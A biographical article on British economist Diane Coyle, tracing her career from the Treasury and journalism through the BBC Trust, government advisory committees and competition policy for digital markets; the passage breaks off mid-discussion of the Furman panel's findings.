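# Diane Coyle: economist, journalist, public servant and Cambridge professor

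## Who is Diane Coyle, and how did she become a public economist?

Dame Diane Coyle (born 1961) is a British economist who works on digital technology, productivity and the statistics governments use to judge how an economy is doing. Since March 2018 she has been Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. She co-directed the university's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and is now Research Director of its successor, the Bennett School of Public Policy. She also sits on the UK government's Industrial Strategy Advisory Council and advises the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator. According to her Bennett School staff page, *Professor Diane Coyle*, the question behind all her work is what it means for the economy to improve, and who benefits.

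Coyle came to Cambridge late in her career, after working mostly outside universities. She finished her doctorate in 1985 and did not become a professor until 2014, when she was in her early fifties. In between, she worked for the Treasury, a forecasting firm, two magazines, a national newspaper and her own consultancy, and sat on several official bodies. She is a public economist in that she explains economics to non-economists and has applied it in public posts.

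The dates of Coyle's positions below come from her October 2025 CV, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Professor Dame Diane Coyle*. The rest comes from honours lists and later announcements.

| Years | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 1981 | BA in philosophy, politics and economics, Brasenose College, Oxford |
| 1985 | PhD in economics, Harvard University |
| 1985–86 | Senior Economic Assistant, HM Treasury |
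| 1986–88 | Senior Economist, DRI Europe |
| 1988–89 | Writer, business section, *The Economist* |
| 1989–93 | Europe editor and features editor, *Investors Chronicle* |
| 1993–2001 | Economics editor, *The Independent* |
| 2000 | Wincott Award, senior financial journalist |
| 2001 | Founder, Enlightenment Economics |
| 2001–09 | Member, Competition Commission |
| 2006–15 | BBC trustee; vice-chair May 2011–April 2015; acting chair May–October 2014 |
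| 2007–12 | Member, Migration Advisory Committee |
| 2009 | OBE |
| 2014–18 | Professor of Economics, University of Manchester |
| 2016–19 | Member, Natural Capital Committee |
| 2018 | CBE |
| 2018– | Bennett Professor of Public Policy, Cambridge |
| 2018–19 | Member, Digital Competition Expert Panel |
| 2023 | DBE |
| 2026–27 | President-Elect, Royal Economic Society |

Several of these dates differ in other biographies, including one from her own institute. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Diane Coyle receives honorary degree from Bristol* (2019) lists her as vice-chair of the BBC Trust from 2006 to 2014 and as a member of the Migration Advisory Committee from 2009 to 2014. The BBC dates seem to combine her first year as a trustee with her time as acting chair. Elsewhere her vice-chairmanship runs to 2016, although the trade press was already reporting her departure in January 2015.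 Her *Investors Chronicle* years sometimes appear as 1993 to 2001, when she was at *The Independent*. The CV is the safest guide because it lists every post in order and gives months for those at the BBC.

### From Bury to the Treasury

Coyle grew up in Bury, a mill town north of Manchester. In a speech in Barcelona in May 2026, she said that her parents, aunts and uncles had mostly worked in the textile mills and had all left school at 14 (Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, *Ceremony to award an honorary doctorate to Dr Diane Coyle*, 2026). About 3% of young people in Britain went to university in the year she was born, she said, and 14% in the year she went. She said she went because she loved learning, wanted to get away from narrow horizons, and did not want to end up weaving cotton or out of work.

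Coyle went from Bury Grammar School to Brasenose College, Oxford, to study philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), a degree taken by many British politicians and civil servants. She said in Barcelona that having one of her Oxford tutors was among the great strokes of luck in her life, because the tutor taught her that good questions matter more than correct answers.

She moved from Oxford to Harvard, where her doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Behaviour of Employment* (1985), examined how employment changes over the business cycle, as an economy moves between boom and slump. Two measures, gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity, are important to that subject and to nearly everything she has written since. GDP is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, counted mostly at market prices. It includes only final goods and services to avoid double counting.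 For example, the price of a loaf already covers the flour the bakery bought. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. Finance ministries watch it closely because, over decades, it limits how far pay can rise.

The business cycle interests labour economists because employment and output do not change at the same rate. If a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a week and its orders fall to 900, it will rarely sack ten people at once, because it must honour their contracts for a time and would later have to pay to hire and train replacements. If it lets three go, the remaining 97 make about 9.3 chairs each instead of 10. Productivity has dropped by 7%, although nobody has become worse at making chairs, so a reader who does not know what caused the drop can misinterpret it.

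At Harvard she also wrote a technical paper on forecasting, *Conditional Projection by Means of Kalman Filtering* (1984), with Richard Clarida, who later became vice chair of the US Federal Reserve. A conditional projection is a forecast based on an assumption, such as what inflation will do if interest rates follow a particular path. The paper used a Kalman filter, which estimates something that can't be observed directly and updates the estimate as new data arrive.

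Coyle worked in economic forecasting for the next few years. She joined the Treasury in 1985 as a Senior Economic Assistant, a junior grade despite its name, and left after a year for DRI Europe, the European arm of an American company that sold economic models and projections to businesses and governments. She has continued to study the Treasury since then, most recently as co-author of *The Myth of Treasury Control*, a book on public spending that Oxford University Press scheduled for 2026.

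### Journalism and *The Weightless World*

In 1988 Coyle moved into journalism, first in the business section of *The Economist* and a year later at *Investors Chronicle*, a weekly for private investors. She became economics editor of *The Independent* in 1993 and stayed for eight years. When she started, Britain had just been forced out of the European system of fixed exchange rates. During her time there, the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, and the dotcom boom came and went.

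Besides reporting, Coyle argued for Britain to join the single European currency in *Britain and EMU*, a pamphlet published in March 1997 by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. In 2003 she, David Begg and other economists wrote a report on what staying out would cost. Britain did not join, and the euro area's debt crisis a few years later made the case for joining much harder to defend.

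Her first book, *The Weightless World*, came out in November 1997. It was about what she called the weightless economy, in which value lies increasingly in ideas, software and services rather than physical goods. Danny Quah, an economist at the London School of Economics with whom she later wrote a paper, had used the phrase in a title the year before. Coyle started from the observation that rich countries had multiplied the value of their output many times over during the twentieth century without a comparable increase in its weight. More and more, people were paying for a product's design, the research behind it or the service that came with it.

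Weightless goods differ from heavy ones in how their costs rise with output. A steelmaker needs roughly twice as much ore and coal to make twice as much steel, while a software company spends heavily on the first copy of a program and almost nothing on each additional one. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A firm that gets ahead in such a market can therefore serve all of it cheaply, and its rivals, who must pay to develop their own products, may never catch up.

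Coyle was at least as interested in how this would affect people as in how it would affect firms. She expected working lives to become less predictable and wanted governments to redesign their institutions accordingly. She offered the book as a contribution to a "radical centre" in politics. Her other writing from this period includes *Jobs in a Weightless World* and *Britain's Urban Boom*, both from 1998, and a chapter on unpredictability and exclusion from 2000.

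The central claim of Coyle's 1997 book has held up very well. Most of the world's largest companies by market value now earn their money from software, data, designs and brands, and several of the best-known manufacturers own few factories. Joan Torrent, the economist who gave the address in Coyle's honour in Barcelona, singled out the book as an early account of an economy that runs on intangible and digital assets.

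Her attention to cities has also aged well, because location has mostly come to matter more. That was less predictable at the time. Frances Cairncross, then at *The Economist*, published *The Death of Distance* in the same year, and many people expected cheap communication to make location stop mattering. In her Barcelona speech, Coyle described better-paid jobs concentrating in cities and going to graduates, while smaller towns and rural areas got worse ones.

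The optimism has held up less well. Coyle followed *The Weightless World* in 2001 with *Paradoxes of Prosperity*, subtitled "why the new capitalism benefits all". Torrent quoted a much later passage in which she observes that living standards in rich economies have grown more slowly despite remarkable innovation, and that politics has become more contentious as a result. The two views are hard to reconcile, and she has spent much of her academic career studying the gap between them.

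The word "weightless" also fits today's economy less well than it fit the economy of 1997. Digital services run on chips, cables and data centres. A 2024 paper on computing power and the governance of AI, which Coyle wrote with Girish Sastry and others, treats this physical side as the easiest place for governments to intervene. The paper's reasoning, as Torrent noted in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya address, is that computing hardware can be detected and counted and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

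### Enlightenment Economics

Coyle left *The Independent* in 2001 and founded Enlightenment Economics, a consultancy specialising in new technologies and globalisation. According to Churchill College's *Professor Dame Diane Coyle*, much of its work has concerned the effects of mobile phones in developing countries.

An early example is *Africa: The Impact of Mobile Phones*, a collection of studies that she edited and Vodafone published in March 2005. Among poor countries, those with more phones tend to be richer, and the collection tried to find out whether phones helped explain the difference. Leonard Waverman, Meloria Meschi and Melvyn Fuss compared economic growth in 92 countries between 1980 and 2003, and other contributors surveyed households and small businesses in Africa about how they used their phones.

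In the comparison across countries, GDP per head grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster in a developing country that had ten more mobile phones per 100 people between 1996 and 2003 than in an otherwise similar one. Newspapers picked up this figure, which compounds to an economy nearly 5% larger over eight years. In the surveys, roughly six in ten small businesses in South Africa and in Egypt linked their phones to higher profits. Mobile phones helped in places where few people had ever had a landline because a trader could ring ahead to ask a price or check a delivery instead of making a day's journey.

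The research warrants caution, partly because Vodafone paid for it and sold mobile service in several of the countries concerned, so it had a stake in a favourable answer. Fast-growing countries also buy more phones, so it is difficult to tell from comparisons between countries whether the phones or the growth came first, even with careful statistical adjustment. Business owners' accounts of why their profits rose are even weaker evidence.

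Two years later, the economist Robert Jensen published better evidence. He studied fishing communities along the coast of Kerala, in India, as phone coverage reached one stretch after another. Once fishermen could phone several markets before landing, they stopped dumping unsold fish. Their profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less. Because coverage reached otherwise similar places at different times, his result is not open to the same doubt about cause and effect. It supports the mechanism in the Vodafone collection but does not confirm the 0.6 figure.

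Coyle edited similar volumes on payments by phone (2007, for Vodafone and Nokia), on India (2009) and on the allocation of radio spectrum in emerging markets (2014). The payments volume appeared four months after the launch of M-Pesa, a service that let millions of Kenyans without bank accounts send money by text message. Vodafone part-owned Safaricom, the Kenyan operator that launched it.

The consultancy left her free to take part-time public posts. In the year she founded it, she joined the Competition Commission, which at the time investigated mergers and markets in depth. She later took posts at the BBC and on government committees.

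### Teaching economics, and explaining it

Coyle kept writing for general readers after she left the newspaper. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2002) introduces economics through everyday and disreputable examples, and *The Soulful Science* (2007) defends economists against the charge that they care only about money. That defence became harder to make after the financial crisis of 2008, which few economists had seen coming.

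In February 2012 she organised and chaired a conference at the Bank of England called "Teaching Economics After the Crisis". Much of the pressure for it came from employers, including the government's economic service. They complained that new graduates could solve the models in their textbooks but knew little economic history, had rarely handled messy data and struggled to explain a result to anyone outside the field. Coyle edited a book from the debate, *What's the Use of Economics?*, published that September. According to her Bennett School of Public Policy CV, she also chaired a steering group on reform of the economics curriculum in UK universities.

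The most lasting product of that period is CORE, a free online economics course with its own textbook, *The Economy*. Wendy Carlin of University College London led the project. Coyle was a founding member of its advisory board, co-wrote the unit on innovation and was a trustee from 2017 to 2020. CORE starts with the history of growth and inequality, rather than with supply and demand in an idealised market as a conventional first-year course does, and introduces theory as students need it to explain what they have seen.

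Some critics thought this did not go nearly far enough. Students at Manchester had founded a Post-Crash Economics Society, part of a wider movement for universities to teach rival schools of thought, such as Marxian or post-Keynesian economics, alongside the mainstream. CORE teaches a better version of the mainstream, but to these students it was still only one approach. Coyle, who became a professor at Manchester in 2014, sides with the reformers rather than the pluralists. She wants more diversity in the profession and closer ties with other social sciences, but in a passage that Torrent quoted she welcomes "a more capacious modern mainstream", one that keeps the conventional attention to incentives and adds psychology, institutions and history. The underlying disagreement is about whether the failures of 2008 were failures of economics itself or of the narrow form of it that students were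 learning.

Her other venture in explaining economics was a festival in Bristol. She raised the idea on Twitter, and Andrew Kelly, who ran the city's Festival of Ideas, offered a venue. The University of Bristol's *Professor Diane Coyle CBE FAcSS*, which recounts this exchange, describes the festival as the only one of its kind in the UK. Nobel laureates, chief economists, politicians and journalists appear before audiences of about 4,000, and Coyle says the aim is for economists to meet "normal people". Churchill College dates the start to 2011, but her CV lists her as directing the programme for 12 years up to 2024, which suggests it began in 2012.

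She also helped found the Economics Observatory, a website where academic economists answer questions of public interest, and wrote an online course in policy economics that Oxford has run since 2014. Her newest teaching project is a master's degree in digital policy at Cambridge. She designed the course, according to Churchill College's *Building evidence based policy*, and it took applications for a first intake in October 2026.

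### Honours

Her first notable prize was the Wincott Award for senior financial journalist in 2000. Her three state honours follow the widening of her work fairly closely. She received an OBE in 2009 for services to economics, and a CBE in 2018 for services to economics and the public understanding of economics. In 2023 she became a Dame Commander (DBE), and the Royal Statistical Society's *King's Birthday Honours* gives the formal reason as "for services to economics". The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Renowned economist Diane Coyle recognised in the King's Birthday Honours List* (2023) also cites her contributions to economic policy and practice and her commitment to public service.

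In 2017 Coyle and Benjamin Mitra-Kahn were among the winners of the first Indigo Prize, for a proposal to overhaul GDP. A 2024 article of hers on putting a value on data won an outstanding paper award from the US National Association for Business Economics. The Academy of Social Sciences elected her a fellow in 2016, and the Royal Economic Society did so in 2025. She is an honorary fellow of her old Oxford college, of Cambridge's Judge Business School and of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, whose council she chaired from 2013 to 2020.

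Universities have given Coyle five honorary doctorates. Portsmouth awarded the first in 2015. Bristol followed in 2019, under its general criterion of outstanding achievement in a field that fits the university's mission. York awarded one in 2022 for an outstanding contribution to society, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett Institute director honoured for work in economics and public policy* (2022). Glasgow awarded one in 2025, citing her case for greater diversity in economics and her books for non-specialists (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

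The fifth is the Barcelona degree of 7 May 2026, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *World renowned economist Diane Coyle receives honorary doctorate* (2026) attributes the award to her academic and institutional career and her contribution to contemporary economic thought. The university's own decision also mentions her influence on the design and analysis of public policy.

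Coyle is due to become President of the Royal Economic Society, the learned society for British economists. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Dame Diane Coyle appointed President-Elect of The Royal Economic Society* (2026) announced in June 2026 that she would be President-Elect for 2026–27 and take over as President in 2027–28. Until then, Tony Venables of Oxford holds the office for a one-year term.

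## What did she do at the BBC Trust and on government committees?

Coyle's longest public appointment was at the BBC, Britain's public service broadcaster. It gets most of its money from the licence fee, a flat annual charge on households that watch live television. Until the end of 2006, a Board of Governors both supervised the BBC and defended it against critics. That arrangement broke down in January 2004, when Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly criticised the governors for standing by a disputed report without checking it properly. The chairman and the director-general both resigned. Deech (2012), a former governor, said in the lecture *The BBC* that the affair put reform on the agenda.

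A new royal charter replaced the BBC's governors with the BBC Trust in January 2007. Twelve part-time trustees oversaw the BBC, while a separate Executive Board ran it. Licence-fee payers can't take their money elsewhere if they dislike the service, so somebody has to protect their interests. Leaving this to ministers is risky because the BBC reports on them. The charter therefore gave the job to the Trust, which was part of the BBC but independent of its managers. The Trust also had to hold the executives to account and consider the BBC's effect on commercial rivals.

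Deech recorded the obvious objection that the Trust could not champion both the people who paid for the BBC and the people who managed it. When something went wrong, trustees had to investigate the BBC and answer for it at the same time.

Coyle became vice-chair of the BBC Trust in 2011. The vice-chair stood in for the chair when necessary and otherwise shared in decisions like any other trustee. Before then, her most visible work was on proposals for new services. She chaired the Trust's Strategic Approvals Committee, and in 2010 she and Christopher Woolard wrote *Public Value in Practice*, a Trust publication that her Bennett School of Public Policy CV lists among her books.

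### The public value test

The BBC can damage competitors in a way that ordinary companies can't, because it gives its services away and the licence fee covers the cost. The public value test was the Trust's procedure for weighing a proposed service's public benefit against that damage. The rules are in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *An Agreement Between Her Majesty's Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport and the British Broadcasting Corporation* (2006). The procedure went as follows:

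1. The Trust decided whether the change was significant enough to need a test. It considered the likely effect on users and others, the cost, how new the activity was for the BBC and how long it would last.
2. The Trust assessed public value. It had to consider what licence-fee payers would gain as individuals, what society would gain and whether the change was worth the money, and it had to consult the public.
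3. Ofcom, the communications regulator, assessed the effect on the market, normally within three months. A steering group with equal numbers from the Trust and Ofcom set the terms, but the findings were Ofcom's.
4. The Trust published both assessments, reached a provisional conclusion and consulted on it.
5. The Trust made a final decision, normally within six months of starting the test. It could approve the change only if the likely public value justified any likely harm to the market.

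The culture secretary could then veto a new service if the Trust had not followed the proper process, but could not reconsider the service's merits.

The first proposals to go through the test, in 2007, were for the BBC's on-demand services, including iPlayer. Coyle chaired the steering group, and 10,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation, according to The Media Leader's *BBC Trust gives iPlayer final approval*. The Trust approved iPlayer with limits. BBC managers had wanted to let viewers keep downloaded programmes for 13 weeks, but the Trust cut this to 30 days, the legal newsletter IRIS reported.

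The Trust rejected a plan for local video. In May 2008 BBC managers had asked to add video news, sport and weather to local websites in 60 areas, with five more services in Welsh. The plan would have involved around 400 staff and £68 million over four years (Prosser, 2009, *BBC Plans for Local Video Rejected*). Newspaper groups, whose advertising was already moving online, objected strongly.

Ofcom's *Market Impact Assessment of the BBC's Local Video Service* (2008) relied mainly on a survey of 2,373 people, who watched a clip explaining the service. Of these, 37% said they would definitely or probably use it, as did 47% of those with broadband at home. People tend to overstate their interest in new services, so Ofcom used the answers to estimate a wide range of 2.1 million to 8 million users by 2013–14. At an average of £17 million a year, the service would cost between £2 and £8 per user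 annually.

Most prospective users said their other habits would not change. Among those who already read a paid-for local daily, 22% said they would read it less or stop. The figure for users of local newspaper websites was 19%, but this is very rough because the group had only 82 people. Ofcom estimated that existing commercial services would lose no more than about 4% of their annual revenue.

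Ofcom was less concerned about the 4% loss than about the possibility that a large free competitor might discourage newspapers from making their planned investments in online news. It admitted that the commercial prospects of those plans were highly uncertain even without the BBC. It considered delaying the launch and requiring more links to newspaper sites, but thought neither would offset the harm. The case therefore depended on whether the Trust found strong public value.

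It did not. People without broadband, many of whom had low incomes or lived in remote areas, would get nothing from the service. Younger people wanted things the BBC didn't offer, such as cinema listings, and older people wanted better regional television. *BBC video decision*, from the regional press news site HoldtheFrontPage, reports that the most likely users, people aged 34 to 45, had little time to search for local stories online.

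The Trust announced its provisional rejection of the online local video news service in November 2008 and confirmed the decision the following February. Coyle, speaking for the Trust, said that a broadband-only service was "unlikely to achieve what they [licence-fee payers] want" and that the BBC should improve its existing regional services instead. The Independent, her old newspaper, carried the statement in *BBC Trust rejects online local video news service*.

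Newspaper owners were delighted, but the National Union of Journalists called the decision a missed opportunity, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *BBC Trust rejects local video plan*. The union argued that the owners had spent years cutting jobs and had now stopped the BBC creating any. Local papers went on losing staff and titles, which gives the union's argument some support. From 2018 the BBC was paying for about 150 reporters at local news organisations to cover councils. The Trust's finding on public value looks sounder than the hope that protecting local papers would lead to much investment.

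Coyle also announced the Trust's approval of Project Canvas, a joint venture, later called YouView, to bring on-demand programmes to television sets. The Trust again attached conditions, one being that the BBC's costs could not exceed the estimate by more than 20% over five years, the legal news service Out-Law reported.

### Acting chair in 2014

Lord Patten, the former Conservative minister who had chaired the Trust since 2011, resigned on 6 May 2014 on his doctors' advice after heart surgery (Press Gazette, *Lord Patten steps down as BBC Trust chairman after heart surgery*, 2014). Coyle took over while the government looked for a successor.

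The Trust's most substantial work during her months in charge was a review of the BBC's four main television channels, published in July. The Trust told BBC One to take more creative risks. A few long-running programmes filled nearly two-thirds of the channel's weekday schedule before 9pm (Digital TV Europe's *BBC should take more risks, appeal more to minority viewers, says Trust*, 2014). The average BBC One viewer was 59, up from 56 in 2010–11, and BBC television was losing young and ethnic minority viewers fastest (Advanced Television's *BBC Trust*, 2014). The Trust had also reviewed BBC news. Coyle said that audiences still trusted it more than any rival but that it needed to innovate (Press Gazette's *BBC annual report*).

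She had made the case about BBC One herself in a lecture at the London School of Economics on 23 June, *A 21st Century BBC* (Coyle, 2014). She began with a clip of Brian Redhead, a presenter with a northern accent who had been one of the voices of the BBC for her as a child. In an interview that week, *Five minutes with Diane Coyle* (Suss, 2014), she said she wanted the BBC to reflect region and class as well as sex and ethnicity.

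In the more contentious part of the lecture, about politicians, Coyle said the BBC was "less independent than it used to be", according to Digital TV Europe's *BBC 'plays it too safe' says acting Trust chair* (2014). As one example, she said the Trust and the executives were appearing before parliamentary committees more than once a month. She wanted clear ground rules with the government and wanted to keep the licence fee.

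Lis Howell, a former managing editor at Sky News, thought these two wishes conflicted. She argued in openDemocracy's *To be or not to be* that if a kind of tax pays for the BBC, elected politicians are entitled to a say in how it spends the money. She proposed a smaller licence fee for core services, with subscriptions for the rest. Coyle argued in the interview with Suss that charging everyone keeps the cost per household down, to less than 40p a day at the time, and gives the country a shared culture. Howell had a point about accountability, but subscriptions would have ended the universal service that Coyle was defending.

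Howell still thought Coyle would make a good permanent chair, but the government made the choice. *Appointing a BBC Trust Chair* (2014) describes a process in which the culture secretary met the suitable candidates, ministers picked one and a committee of MPs questioned that person. Ministers chose Rona Fairhead, former chief executive of the Financial Times Group, who started in October. Coyle went back to being vice-chair until the following April.

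### The Trust's failures, and its replacement

The Trust's reputation suffered most from two failures of financial oversight. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the BBC had paid £25 million in severance to 150 senior managers over three years. Some got more than their contracts required. One deputy director-general received almost £1 million.

The Trust replied that a committee of the Executive Board had been responsible for these payments, and that nobody had told trustees the payments exceeded what the BBC owed. Mark Thompson, the director-general at the time, said that trustees had known. Patten gave the Trust's side at a bad-tempered parliamentary hearing in September 2013, along with his predecessor and another trustee.

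The Trust itself was responsible for the settlement with George Entwistle, who resigned as director-general in November 2012 after 54 days in the job. It agreed to pay him £450,000, a full year's salary, when his contract entitled him to half that. Patten said a quick agreement had avoided a longer and possibly costlier dispute, but MPs on the Public Accounts Committee were scathing.

The other failure was the Digital Media Initiative, a system meant to let staff make, store and share programmes from their desks without videotape. The BBC abandoned it in May 2013, having lost about £98 million. The Trust said it had relied on assurances from managers that turned out to be wrong, and commissioned the accountants PwC to find out why. Its explanation was probably true, but a supervisor that learns of trouble only when managers report it provides little supervision. Coyle was vice-chair when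 both failures came to light and shared the Trust's collective responsibility, although others made its case in public.

In 2016 Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the BBC's governance for the government. He called the Trust model flawed because it "conflates governance and regulatory functions" (*Independent review recommends overhaul of how the BBC is governed*). He recommended a single board with a majority of non-executive directors, and regulation by Ofcom (Clementi, 2016, *A Review of the Governance and Regulation of the BBC*). The government agreed, and Ofcom took over on 3 April 2017.

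In *The governance of the BBC* (2024), Coyle argues that changing the structure was not the best response to editorial and cultural crises, and that the present model does not adequately protect licence-fee payers or the BBC's independence. She is hardly a neutral judge of the body that replaced her own. But the new structure has not prevented crises either. In November 2025 another director-general, Tim Davie, resigned after a row over how a BBC programme had edited a speech by Donald Trump. The government is now reviewing the charter again, and Coyle has joined the debate, including on a panel for The Constitution Unit's *The future of BBC governance*.

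### The Browne Review of university funding

While she was a trustee, Coyle sat on a seven-member panel on how to pay for universities in England. The Labour government appointed it in November 2009 under Lord Browne, the former head of BP. By the time it reported in October 2010, a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats was in power and looking for spending cuts.

At the time, universities could charge students up to £3,290 a year. The panel recommended removing the limit and using a levy to discourage high fees. A university would keep everything up to £6,000 and a shrinking share of anything above that, so one charging £9,000 would keep about £7,650. Students would pay nothing in advance. They would borrow the money and, as graduates, repay 9% of their earnings above £21,000 instead of £15,000. A graduate earning £25,000 would repay £360 a year instead of £900, but for longer.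 The government would write off any debt left after 30 years.

The government kept the £21,000 threshold but rejected unlimited fees. It set a maximum of £9,000 from 2012 and dropped the levy. Ministers expected few universities to charge near the maximum, but most did, since without the levy they lost nothing by doing so. The government also cut most of its direct funding for teaching.

Students protested in large numbers, and many were furious with the Liberal Democrats, who had promised to vote against any increase in tuition fees. Some critics feared that debt would put off poorer applicants. This proved largely wrong for school-leavers, whose entry rates kept rising. But part-time study fell steeply, especially among older students, even though the panel had wanted to extend loans to part-timers. Other critics, notably the literary historian Stefan Collini, objected to the panel's view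 of students as customers whose choices should decide what universities teach.

### How to tell whether an occupation is short of workers

Coyle joined the Migration Advisory Committee at its start in 2007. It advised the government on which jobs employers could fill more easily from outside the European Economic Area. If an occupation was on the official shortage list, employers did not first have to advertise the job to workers already in Britain. This gave employers good reason to claim a shortage, so the committee needed a way to check their claims.

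In its first report, in 2008, the committee asked whether an occupation was skilled, whether it was short of workers and whether migration was a sensible response. It assessed skill using pay, qualifications and the official classification of jobs. It assessed shortage using 12 statistical indicators, including pay growth, how long vacancies stayed open, unemployment in the occupation and employers' survey responses. It set a threshold for each indicator, and generally treated an occupation as short of workers if it passed the threshold on at least half of the indicators with usable data. National statistics often group quite different jobs together, so the committee also took evidence from employers and unions.

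Deciding whether migration was sensible involved the most judgement. A firm that can't find welders at £10 an hour may find them at £12, or it could train some or buy machines that need fewer of them. Letting it recruit abroad removes much of the pressure to do any of this. But training can take years, and in social care, where councils pay for many places, a care home often can't raise wages without more public money. The committee had to decide case by case whether employers had realistic alternatives to recruiting abroad.

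The committee's first recommended list covered about 700,000 jobs, down from roughly a million under the previous rules. The method made lobbying harder but could not settle whether employers facing a shortage should have to pay more, which is partly a political question. The committee advised ministers, who made the decision.

### Other advisory posts

The Natural Capital Committee advised ministers on looking after assets such as soils, rivers and woodland, and on a 25-year plan for the environment. The National Infrastructure Commission, which Coyle served first on an expert panel and later as an adviser, assessed what transport, energy and other networks the country would need over the following decades. In 2017 she was also a member of the Industrial Strategy Commission, an independent inquiry in which academics and policy specialists examined what a long-term industrial strategy should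 contain. The government's own Industrial Strategy Council then had to judge whether ministers' strategy was working. Its successor, the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, advises on the present ten-year strategy. The New Towns Taskforce, chaired by Sir Michael Lyons, the first permanent chair of the BBC Trust, had to recommend places in England for new communities of at least 10,000 homes each. It proposed 12 sites in September 2025.

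Coyle's October 2025 CV from the Bennett School of Public Policy lists only one of these posts as current, the one on the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council. It dates her work on the New Towns Taskforce to 2024–25 and shows her term as an adviser to the CMA running into 2026.

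## What part has she played in competition policy for digital markets?

Coyle joined the Competition Commission in 2001. Unlike most of the government bodies she served on, which could only advise ministers, it could stop companies from merging. Its members had to predict what a market would look like with and without a merger, a problem that recurs throughout the work on technology companies she did ten years after leaving the Commission.

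The Commission did not choose its own cases. The Office of Fair Trading looked at about 200 mergers a year and referred around 15, according to the Competition Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2005/2006* (2006). The chairman then picked a group for each case, usually four or five members and never fewer than three. Ministers appointed members for eight years, for their experience and not as representatives of any interest.

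A group had 24 weeks to investigate a merger, or 32 at most. It sent out questionnaires, held hearings and published provisional findings so that the companies could reply. Then it decided whether the merger would cause a "substantial lessening of competition", which might mean higher prices, worse service or less choice. If so, it could block the merger or make the buyer sell part of what it had bought. The Commission's staff did much of the analysis, but the group made the decision.

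### A case she chaired

In December 2006 the Office of Fair Trading referred Thermo Electron's purchase of GV Instruments, a Manchester company, and Coyle chaired the group of three that examined it. Both firms made isotope ratio mass spectrometers, which measure the proportions of different forms of an element in a sample. Scientists use them to study past climates and to check where food came from. The deal was worth only about £11.6 million, according to analytica-world's *Thermo Electron Acquires Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry Provider GV Instruments Ltd*, but it combined the two largest suppliers in the UK.

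Thermo argued that GV would otherwise have gone into liquidation, and that customers had therefore lost almost nothing. The Competition Commission reported that the group agreed GV would most likely have failed, but thought another company would then have bought at least two of GV's product lines and competed with Thermo. A rival had also announced an instrument, but the group gave this little weight because significant sales were some years away.

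The group found a substantial lessening of competition in two types of instrument, gas and thermal ionisation, and none in a third. Thermo agreed to sell either the whole of GV or those two lines. In July 2007 Coyle signed the undertakings that made this agreement binding (Competition Commission, 2007), and Thermo had sold both lines by February 2008.

Coyle also sat on Competition Commission groups that cleared mergers, and two of these had to judge how quickly the internet would change a market. In 2006 her group let the bookseller Waterstone's take over Ottakar's. The two chains together had about 24% of UK book sales, but the group counted supermarkets and internet retailers among their competitors (Competition Commission, annual report for 2006/07). In 2005 she was one of five members of a group that cleared a merger between networks carrying orders and invoices between businesses, partly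 because customers could switch to direct connections over the internet. Two members, whom the Commission did not name, dissented.

The CMA kept this system when it took over in 2014. Independent groups of at least three people still decide its in-depth merger cases, according to the CMA (2016). The government has proposed that a committee of the CMA's board, with some independent members, decide these cases instead, according to Frontier Economics' response to the consultation.

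### The Furman panel

In the Thermo case the group could look at past tenders and identify possible buyers. When a technology giant buys a start-up in its second year, there is much less evidence to examine. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook bought it in 2012.

In September 2018 the government set up the Digital Competition Expert Panel to examine this and other problems in digital markets. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, chaired it. The other members were Coyle, Amelia Fletcher, Philip Marsden and Derek McAuley, and together the panel covered economics, law and computer science. It took written evidence from more than 60 experts and organisations. All five members signed its report, *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), so Coyle shares its arguments with the other four.

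The panel thought more competition in digital markets was both necessary and possible. This put it between people who saw digital platforms as natural monopolies, which governments should regulate like electricity networks, and people who thought competition was already working well enough. The panel also kept consumer welfare as the aim of competition policy, but understood it broadly enough to include quality, choice and innovation. That set it apart from critics who wanted to attack corporate size and power directly. On publication day, Coyle noted in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Making Digital Competition Possible* (2019) that Elizabeth Warren, then running for US president, had proposed breaking up the largest companies only the week before.

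### Why digital markets tip

A market tips when one firm gets so far ahead that customers and suppliers keep moving to it and rivals cannot catch up. The panel did not think this happened in every digital market, but it saw several forces that made tipping more likely.

One was the economies of scale in software that Coyle had described in *The Weightless World*. Another was network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. When a messaging app grows from 10 users to 20, the number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 190. Most users care about only a few of those connections, but a newcomer with a better app has little to offer someone whose friends all use another one.

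Data adds to the leader's advantage. A search engine with more users learns faster which results people want, and it can charge more for advertisements because it knows more about who will see them. Many people also stick, out of habit, with whatever service their phone came with. The panel also listed brands and the difficulty of raising money to challenge an incumbent.

A single large firm may well be the most efficient arrangement for its users today, but Coyle argued in her article for the Bennett School of Public Policy that they lose out later because some investment and innovation never happen. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure demand for a product that nobody built. The panel added that with more competition, users of free services might have given up less privacy or even received payment for their data.

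The panel argued that antitrust cases had helped to weaken IBM's dominance when the personal computer arrived and Microsoft's when the web did, so neither example showed that technology giants fall without intervention. It thought the current leaders looked more entrenched, and suspected that artificial intelligence would favour them because they held so much data. That suspicion has proved about half right. OpenAI and Anthropic became serious rivals to Google without its store of personal data, but with money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself.

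### More than 400 acquisitions

The panel's most quoted evidence was that the five largest technology firms had made more than 400 acquisitions worldwide over ten years. Competition authorities had blocked none, and had examined or attached conditions to very few. Some purchases removed a possible competitor, as with Instagram. Others took the buyer into a related market, as when Google bought the advertising technology firm DoubleClick, or brought in data that could strengthen the buyer's position, as with WhatsApp.

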